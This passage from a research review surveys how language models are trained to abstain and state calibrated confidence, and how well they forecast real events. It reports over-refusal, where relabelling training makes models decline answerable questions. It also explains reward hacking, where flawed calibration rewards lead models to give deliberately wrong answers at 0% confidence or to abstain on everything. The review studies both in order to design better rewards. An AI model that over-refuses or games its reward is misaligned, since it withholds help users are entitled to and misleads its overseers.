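| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Unanswerable questions, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Unanswerable questions, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Liang and colleagues call the increase in false refusals modest, which is true compared with the starting model. Comparing it with the second row is fairer, because that isolates the effect of the unanswerable questions. Adding them, even with the penalty, made the model decline 20 more of every 100 answerable questions. It gave about 10 fewer correct answers and 10 fewer wrong ones. If its other answers stayed much the same, about half of the answers it withheld would have been right.

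When a question is missing information, a model can do better than declining to answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes a reward that ranks asking for the missing fact first, a conditional answer second and abstaining third. A conditional answer about Suzanne's race might be "$310 if it is 5 km". Asking is less useful when predicting an election, since the user doesn't know the result either.

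### Relabelling facts the model gets wrong

Refusal-aware instruction tuning targets questions that have answers the particular model doesn't know, unlike impossible maths problems, which nobody can solve. The developer asks the model every question in a training set and replaces the answers to those it gets wrong with "I don't know". The developer then fine-tunes the model on the relabelled set. Kang and colleagues' "I don't know" labels for unfamiliar trivia worked in much the same way.

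Mixing unanswerable questions into training reduces wrong answers, but it can also make a model refuse many questions it could have answered correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The drop can be larger on questions unlike the training data. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on fill-in-the-blank facts using R-Tuning, a well-known version of the method, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 26%.

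Zhu and colleagues identify two causes. One is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. A model may correctly answer which city has O'Hare International Airport but not which has Chicago Rockford International Airport. Training it to answer the first question and decline the second may make it decline both.

The other cause is that fine-tuning changes what a model can recall, while the labels still reflect what it got wrong at the start. After Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on material it already knew well, it improved on 69% of the questions for which its correctness had been below 0.5. Plain relabelling would still have trained it to decline those questions.

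### Attempts to correct over-refusal

Zhu and colleagues' correction, CRaFT, starts with a short trial of fine-tuning and drops the unknown questions on which the model improves. It then keeps the known questions the model is most certain about and the unknown ones it is least certain about. Some of the same researchers later developed *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how each "I don't know" example would change the model. It favours examples that teach the model to decline unknown questions with the least effect on known ones.

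The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on MMLU. The score in the last column is:

score = correct − wrong × (correct before training ÷ wrong before training)

A model that declines questions at random scores zero, so a positive score means that it withholds wrong answers more often than right ones.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.8% | 33.1% | About 0% | 0 |
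| Prompt allowing "I don't know" | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 15.7 |
| Plain relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 20.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 34.0 |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% | 36.4 |

The corrections made the models better at declining the right questions, but they didn't restore the lost answers. In the CRaFT experiments, plain relabelling gave more correct answers than CRaFT in seven of eight comparisons, although CRaFT scored better in all eight.

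The gains were also weaker outside the training data. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B scored −4.4 after GRAIT, worse than declining at random, while the model before GRAIT scored 5.0 when prompted to say "I don't know". The GRAIT paper concludes that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated. Examples that more strongly taught the model to decline unknown questions also tended to teach it more strongly to decline known ones (correlation 0.89).

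An and Xu replaced the fixed labels with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". It is rewarded for marking an answer "sure" when at least five of the ten answers agree with it, and "unsure" when fewer do. It gets a separate reward for being correct. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 62% with this method and 26% with R-Tuning.

For open events, however, agreement shows consistency rather than likelihood, so this reward could teach a model to write "sure" about a 45% favourite.

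The benefit also depends on the type of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models trained to decline one type of false answer declined only 28% of another type, whose internal representations varied more from subject to subject. Training on the second type raised that rate to only 33%. A wrong election forecast might resemble this harder type, since it draws on much real knowledge about the candidates, but the experiments didn't include forecasts.

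### Comparing models that answer equally often

A model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods at the same answer rate in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions.

On average, 29% of the answers R-Tuned models gave were wrong. For the starting models, without any fine-tuning, the figure was only 24% at the same answer rate when an outside filter withheld the answers on which repeated samples disagreed most. Relabelling therefore produced worse refusals than a simple filter did.

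Zhang and colleagues then trained the models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which is an accuracy-only reward on a different scale. They added a probe that read the model's internal activations and withheld doubtful answers, and the error rate fell to 21%. This combination also beat TruthRL, a method that rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly, by an average of 1.5 points, though it did better in only 17 of the 27 comparisons.

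Accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama, but a probe fitted after training still worked fairly well. A developer might therefore be able to train for accuracy and use the probe as a separate filter for abstention. The filter's threshold is adjustable, so the same model can be more cautious in some settings than in others. However, fitting the probe requires questions with known answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it works on future events.

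### What each ingredient teaches

Developers can add impossible problems, relabelled facts or resolved forecasting questions to a training mixture. Each trains the model to express doubt for a different reason.

| Addition | What the model has to learn | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible problems | Whether the question has an answer | How likely each possible answer is |
| Relabelled unknown facts | Whether its own answer is likely to be wrong | How to express partial confidence |
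| Resolved forecasting questions with probabilities | How often events like this happen | When to reject a defective question |

Impossible problems are the best match for questions with a missing country or a false premise. Relabelled facts suit questions about facts the model never learned, such as a birthday. Neither addition teaches a model to tell a 45% chance from a 90% chance, so a higher refusal rate isn't evidence of better calibration.

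Relabelling would work especially badly on resolved forecasts. If a model named the favourite in 100 elections, and each favourite had a 60% chance of winning, about 60 answers would be correct and stay unchanged. The other 40 or so would be relabelled "I don't know", although nothing known beforehand distinguished the two groups. The model would learn to name the favourite without hedging about 60% of the time and say "I don't know" the rest of the time.

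Yang and colleagues' version with numerical confidence is closer to a forecast. If a model answers a known question correctly in nine of ten attempts, they train it to say that it is about 90% confident. But that percentage measures how reliably the model recalls a fact, not how likely an event is.

Training on resolved forecasting questions avoids the problem if the reward scores the model's stated probability, as it did when OpenForecaster-8B was trained on a mix of open-ended and yes/no questions. But every question in such a mix has an answer, so the model gets no practice at noticing when a question fails to specify something it needs to, such as the country.

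None of these studies trained a model on all three ingredients, and combining them would require the developer to decide whether open events count as unanswerable. If the developer labelled the 2027 French election unanswerable, the SUM rule would give "I don't know" the full reward of 1 and "Le Pen, 45%" a reward of 0. Under the combined reward that Chandak and colleagues used, "Le Pen, 45%" would earn about 0.65 on average if 45% was her true chance of winning, and "Unknown" at 0% confidence would earn 0.

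## How can training reward confidence that matches the odds?

If a reward scores both the name and the number, it can make "Le Pen, 45%" the best reply to a question about the 2027 French election. Damani and colleagues designed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) to do this. The model gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With correctness equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

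reward = correctness − (*q* − correctness)²

As shown earlier, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*pq* − *q*² on average, which is the same as:

average reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is the penalty for misstating the confidence. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating *p* gives the highest average score for any answer. That score is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by picking the most likely answer. If the betting odds of 1 December 2026 were right, "Le Pen, 45%" would score about 0.20 on average, "Lisnard, 27%" about 0.07, and "Le Pen, 95%" about −0.05.

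The proof assumes only that each answer has some probability of being right, given what the model knows, so it applies equally to a half-remembered fact and an undecided election.

### Why log loss can reward a wrong answer

The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work in place of the squared term. An honest answer would then earn, on average:

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

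If *p* is 0.3, this comes to 0.30 − 0.36 − 0.25 = −0.31. A model could avoid this loss by naming Napoleon as the next president with 0% confidence. That answer is sure to be wrong, but the confidence matches the odds exactly, so the reward is 0.

The table shows the average reward for an honest answer under three reward functions. The last column doubles the squared penalty, a variant that Tan and colleagues tested. Where the average is negative, the model would get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

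| Chance of being right | RLCR | Log penalty | Doubled squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 45% | 0.20 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Under the log penalty, an honest attempt is worth making only if it has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Many open questions have no answer that likely.

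Damani and colleagues' general condition is that, at every stated confidence *q*, the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as any extra calibration penalty it incurs compared with a wrong answer. With the squared penalty, the difference is 1 − 2*q*, which never exceeds the bonus of 1. With the log penalty, it is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

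They tested this on a game of chance. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. After training with the squared penalty, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. After training with the log penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its ECE was a perfect 0.00 but its accuracy was 0%.

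The log version didn't collapse on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy there was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the squared version. The model was probably above the 65% threshold on many of those questions, but few of the draws could have been that predictable. Damani and colleagues suggest that both the data and model size matter.

### What RLCR did to calibration

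For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. The team used GRPO without its division by the standard deviation. They compared RLCR with RLVR, which here means an accuracy-only reward, and tested the models on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

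| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR improved calibration on HotpotQA, the task it was trained on, and worsened it on other tests. The same rise in confidence can explain both results. If nearly all the error was overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 93% for the base model and 100% for the RLVR model on both kinds of test. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank there even though the model became more confident. The gap grew on the other tests because accuracy barely changed.

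RLCR nearly eliminated the gap on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other tests, its ECE was 0.21, which is less than half of RLVR's but still large. The model could also be confident in contradictory answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up their confidences, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on other tests.

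Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis. The size of the benefit depends on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reached an ECE of only 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 for RLVR.

Damani and colleagues didn't test RLCR on future events; their closest test was a game of chance. Chandak and colleagues used the RLCR reward on news events, and added a second accuracy term because the model kept answering "Unknown".

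### Which rewards a model can game

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues generalised the proof to any reward that depends on whether the answer is right and on the stated confidence. They say a reward is "hackable" if a model can gain by answering wrongly or abstaining with low confidence. A reward is safe from this if it meets two conditions:

- Raising the stated confidence from *q* must increase the reward for a right answer and reduce the reward for a wrong one in the ratio (1 − *q*) to *q*. At 45% confidence, for instance, the gain must be 55 for every 45 of loss.
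- At the lowest confidence, a right answer must pay at least as much as a wrong one.

Together, the two conditions make it optimal to give the most likely answer with honest confidence. RLCR only just satisfies the second condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at 0% confidence. Chandak and colleagues' extra accuracy term raises the right answer's reward there to 1, which leaves a wide margin. The log penalty and the doubled squared penalty both fail the second condition. An accuracy-only reward meets the first condition only weakly, because it ignores stated confidence.

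Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. The problem is easy to miss because the same reward did almost no harm on BigMath, a set of maths problems, but reduced accuracy to about zero on DeepMath, another set. Shrinking the log penalty to about a fifth of its size prevented the collapse, because giving up then gives a higher expected reward only when the chance of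 being right is below about 1.3%.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee successful training. Training with one reward that meets them cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Rewards that meet them also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction the theory predicted. A developer who is more worried about overconfidence could choose a reward that penalises it more heavily.

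Tan and colleagues tested these rewards only on HotpotQA and maths, not on future events.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Damani and colleagues proved that the reward is highest when a model gives both its most accurate answer and its most honest confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues argued in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (March 2026) that training for both at once still causes a conflict. They treat a model's confidence on a question as the average confidence of the replies it might write. If the model is overconfident, training can lower that average by making confident replies rarer. But confident replies tend to be right more often, so accuracy falls.

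Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) splits each reply into two parts. The reasoning and answer receive only an ordinary accuracy reward, and the words that state the confidence receive only a calibration reward.

The argument doesn't contradict the RLCR proof, because two goals can share a best solution even if a single training step towards one moves the model away from the other. A model that states its confidence can also become less overconfident by keeping its answer and lowering the number. Two comparisons on Qwen3-8B differ on whether the conflict matters in practice. The second comes from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, which introduced the CalibSFT method in September 2026. The two comparisons used different sets of maths problems, so only the differences within each pair of columns are meaningful.

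| Training | Accuracy, DCPO study | ECE, DCPO study | Accuracy, CalibSFT study | ECE, CalibSFT study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 | 59.3% | 0.344 |
| Accuracy only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 64.2% | 0.315 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 65.3% | 0.145 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 64.7% | 0.122 |

The evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy in maths is weak. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR is 4.3 points less accurate than DCPO, but it is less than one point behind accuracy-only training when both models have to state a confidence, and 3.9 points behind when the accuracy-only model doesn't. The larger drop they highlight, from 40.0% to 32.8%, comes from a single test with 30 problems. In the CalibSFT study, RLCR was slightly more accurate than both accuracy-only training and DCPO.

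The best evidence for separating the rewards is Ma and colleagues' own test of DCPO without the separation. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE doubled from 0.128 to 0.258. The accuracy figures are averages over five tests, two of which have only 30 problems each, so one extra correct answer on either of those moves the average by 0.7 points.

Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's calibration reward isn't a proper scoring rule, which means a model can score best by stating a confidence that differs from its odds of being right. The model loses points in proportion to the distance between its stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the reply's own correctness and the share of correct replies in the group. Suppose the model solves a problem 70% of the time and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 85% for a right reply and 35% for a wrong one.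 If the model can't tell which replies are right, it does best to say 85% every time, although only 70% of them are right.

Ma and colleagues tested DCPO on maths and programming but not on future events, where the group share would mean something different. In maths, the share of correct replies estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem. But if six of eight replies name Le Pen and she wins, the share is 75% because six replies named her, regardless of how likely she was to win. When all eight name her, the share is 100% if she wins and 0% if she loses, so it adds no information beyond the outcome.

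### Teaching a model to use the whole scale

Even the right reward can't reinforce a confidence level the model never gives. Before reinforcement learning, the three open models in the CalibSFT study gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, even on problems they got wrong. During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell, but its confidence got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

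CalibSFT adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply gets a new target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's correctness. If 60% of the replies are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average is still 60%. Most of these targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, so the method draws equal numbers of examples for every value. The model learns to state low confidence after its wrong solutions but doesn't learn to imitate the solutions themselves.

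The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on eight maths tests, the subject of its training, and on eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

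CalibSFT also lowered ECE when the team combined it with four other confidence rewards, including DCPO's. The accuracy-only run repeated the pattern Damani and colleagues had found. ECE improved slightly on maths, from 0.344 to 0.315, but worsened elsewhere, from 0.469 to 0.515.

CalibSFT alone made the model's confidence less informative outside maths, where AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. RLCR then raised it to 0.71. So fine-tuning seems to make the model's confidence more moderate, while reinforcement learning helps it assign higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones.

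The study didn't include future events. For an election, its targets would have the same flaw as DCPO's group share, because the success rate over 50 replies would be the share that happened to name the winner. Training could still start by teaching a model to use the whole confidence scale, but the targets would have to come from another source, such as market prices or how often similar events happen.

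### Odds for several answers at once

A single answer such as "Le Pen, 45%" doesn't show who else might win. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR to lists of answers, each with its own confidence. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, for instance, the model might answer tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus the average squared error of the confidences.

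With three answers per list, this reward favours unlikely answers more than RLCR does. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, given with 5% confidence, adds 0.034 to the average reward, compared with 0.0025 under RLCR, because the calibration penalty for each answer is only a third as large. The model therefore has more reason to list an unlikely answer than one that is certainly wrong.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and programming. The table gives the ECE of the first answer in each list, or of the only answer when a model gives just one.

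| Training | Diagnosis | HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, accuracy only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, RLCR | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, accuracy only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, RLCR | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

With the accuracy-only reward, listing answers improved calibration on all three tasks. With RLCR, it helped on programming, made little difference on diagnosis and worsened calibration on HotpotQA. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of the lists contained the correct answer. Training didn't correct this, presumably because the model rarely tried lower totals. The same tendency might lead a model to turn market prices of 45%, 27% and 15% for three French candidates into 52%, 31% and 17%, leaving no chance for anyone else.

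The lists also covered more possibilities. On HotpotQA, they included the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 22% for three separate samples from the single-answer RLCR model. They also used about a third as many tokens. On diagnosis, however, the first answer on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

None of the three tasks involved future events. AlphaBet's training on Polymarket questions was closer to forecasting, because that model had to give a probability for every listed outcome.

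### Rewards for abstaining at stated stakes

Some users need a decision more than a probability. A developer can reward a model with *t* for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then earns a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above *t*. This is equivalent to the error penalty described earlier, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*).

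Training with a single value of *t* teaches a model little about how confident to be. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, so it only had to learn whether its chance of being correct was above or below 50%. When they then told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than RLVR's 0.37 and far worse than RLCR's 0.03.

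Arora and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining in GracefulRL, a method published in October 2026. They train one model with rewards between 0 and 0.8, and the wording of the prompt signals which one applies. When the reward is 0, the prompt says to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and when it is 0.8, the prompt says to be quite careful and avoid guessing.

Simply adding a reward for abstaining can go badly wrong. With *t* set to 0.4, an ordinary algorithm trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain on every training problem. Once nearly all of a model's replies are abstentions, they earn the same reward, and training has almost nothing to compare them with. GracefulRL instead maximises:

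(1 − *t*) × ln(chance of success) + *t* × ln(1 − chance of error)

The first term falls towards minus infinity as the chance of success approaches zero, so a model that always abstains gets the worst possible score.

This also changes what the model does on a question it can't settle. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of being right. If *p* is at least *t*, the best policy is always to answer. If *p* is lower, it is to answer in a share (1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*) of replies and abstain in the rest. With *t* at 0.8 and Le Pen's chance at 45%, the model would flatly name her about 36% of the time. With a plain reward for abstaining, the best policy would be never to name her. Avoiding the collapse may therefore lead the model to make some unwarranted assertions about open events.

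On problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the most cautious prompt cut the share that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share it got right fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems. At most two thirds of its answers were right, below the 80% at which answering becomes worthwhile, so it was still less careful than the stakes warranted.

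Arora and colleagues also compared GracefulRL with an RLCR model that withheld every answer below a chosen confidence. Across several maths tests, GracefulRL solved more problems at the same error rate. An advantage of the RLCR model is that it gives a confidence score users can compare with any threshold, while GracefulRL only answers or abstains at the level of caution the prompt requests.

In tasks with several steps, a model has to decide repeatedly whether to take another risk. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. When it received a reward of 0.5 for leaving a game unfinished without hitting a mine, it completed 77.4% of test games and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without that reward, it completed 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%, mostly late in the game, when it could gain only by gambling. They didn't test their method, GracefulRL, on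 forecasts of future events.

### Stating the stakes in the question

Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to tests. In their "open-rubric" evaluations, the question includes the penalty for a wrong answer or the credit for abstaining, so a model doesn't have to infer whether the user wants a best guess or only a reliable answer.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They gave abstentions credit of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They ran each condition with and without the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When abstaining earned no credit, the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

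The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right.

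With open rubrics, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. It had lowered all four scores under ordinary accuracy scoring. A developer who used open rubrics would therefore have a reason to adopt the check. The experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models this way. It also used each model's default settings, so it is a poor basis for ranking them.

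SimpleQA has no questions about future events, but the format would suit them. If Le Pen has a 45% chance of winning, a model should name her when abstaining earns 0.4 and abstain when it earns 0.5. Asking the same question with many rewards for abstaining would reveal the probability implied by the model's choices, even if it never outputs one.

Tan and colleagues show that combining such tests across a range of thresholds produces a reward that a model can't game. RLCR's reward is one example. If a test with threshold *t* scores a right answer 1 − *t*, a wrong answer −*t* and abstaining 0, a model that states 45% would answer every test with a threshold below 0.45 and abstain on the rest. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half its RLCR reward. Training a model to state an honest probability is therefore equivalent to training it to choose correctly between answering and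 abstaining at every threshold.

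## How well calibrated are recent models about real events?

The best recent models are close to well calibrated about real events when they can search for news, but others with similar accuracy are noticeably worse calibrated. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models released between April and September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.058, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110.

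### Forecasting from 1 July 2026

The test had 287 yes/no questions, which the models had to answer as if it were 1 July 2026. One question was whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The models could search an archive of older news and live web pages that another model had screened for information from after that date.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 on this many questions if its forecasts filled all ten bins equally. GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but Claude's is probably too high to be due to chance.

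The table converts the paper's accuracy index back to Brier scores. Always forecasting 62%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.236.

| Model | Brier score without search | Brier score with search | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.8 |
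| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.6 |

Search improved every model's Brier score and lowered ECE for seven of the eight, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139. Models that read more pages tended to improve more. Claude was the most accurate without search but read less than one page per question.

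Wang and colleagues also tested two models whose developers had trained them to give calibrated probabilities. Without search, the models scored 0.245 and 0.260, about the same as always predicting 50%.

On about a quarter of the questions, the eight models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25 both with and without search. One question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of 72% to 99%, in line with published industry forecasts. The film took $43.1 million, less than any of those forecasts. Search can't correct an error that all the sources share, so a forecaster who relies on those sources will be confidently wrong.

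Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration in other tests too. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four models made similar predictions about the tournament and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

### KalshiBench and a misread answer format

A widely cited test from December 2025 found much worse results. Nel (2025) built KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The full collection has 1,531 questions, with at most two from any recurring series. Nel randomly selected 300 that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest knowledge cutoff of the five models tested.

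Each model's prompt contained the question, the rules for settling it, and an instruction to be calibrated. The model had to answer yes or no, then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes".

| Model | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Times it answered "no" | Times it put "yes" below 50% | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% |
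| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 65.3% | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% |

Of the five models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score (0.227) than a constant forecast of the 40% base rate (0.241). Nel concluded that all five were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

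However, much of the difference between the models probably comes from the answer format. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It was evidently stating its confidence in its chosen answer, so the scoring treated "no, 95% confident" as a 95% chance of "yes". Three other models often seem to have done the same. Claude's probabilities mostly matched its answers, and it had by far the lowest ECE.

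As a result, the paper contains two incompatible accuracy figures for GPT-5.2 when its stated number was above 90%, about 34% by one measure and 72% by another. The 34% figure is actually the share of those events that happened.

Average confidence is more informative here, because the paper counts a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 15 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 5 points for Claude, and between 9 and 16 points for the others. All five models therefore seem to have been overconfident, but by much less than most of the reported ECEs suggest.

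The comparison with base rates is also doubtful. If GPT-5.2 had stated 80% confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been about 0.248, close to the base-rate score and far better than the reported 0.433.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, avoided this ambiguity by asking only for a probability. They gave 3,000 Polymarket questions to six models without search access. On the half that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Of the two older Qwen models, the smaller did worse than the base rate and the larger did about as well as it.

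Newer Claude models were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. This is surprising because Li and colleagues list cutoffs after June 2025 for three of the four, including Opus 4.6, so their training data may include some of the outcomes.

Models can also be too cautious. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that strong models tended to give 25% confidence on unknowable questions, the test's minimum, meaning "I don't know", even when their guesses were right far more often than that.

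### Comparisons with human forecasters

In the fairest comparisons, people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests on Metaculus between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals won all four, though one win could have been due to chance.

In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Start-ups had built the best systems from several companies' models, sometimes with data that ordinary chatbots can't easily reach. A tournament ranking measures overall forecasting skill, so the winner isn't necessarily the best calibrated.

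The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, relies on a less direct comparison. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, explains that the latest models answered none of the same questions as the initial group of superforecasters. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for how hard the questions were.

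Good Judgment, which provides forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It argues that some of the benchmark's market questions can be settled from sports databases or climate records, and so are unlike the new situations its clients ask about. It also questions whether the leading systems forecast independently of the market.

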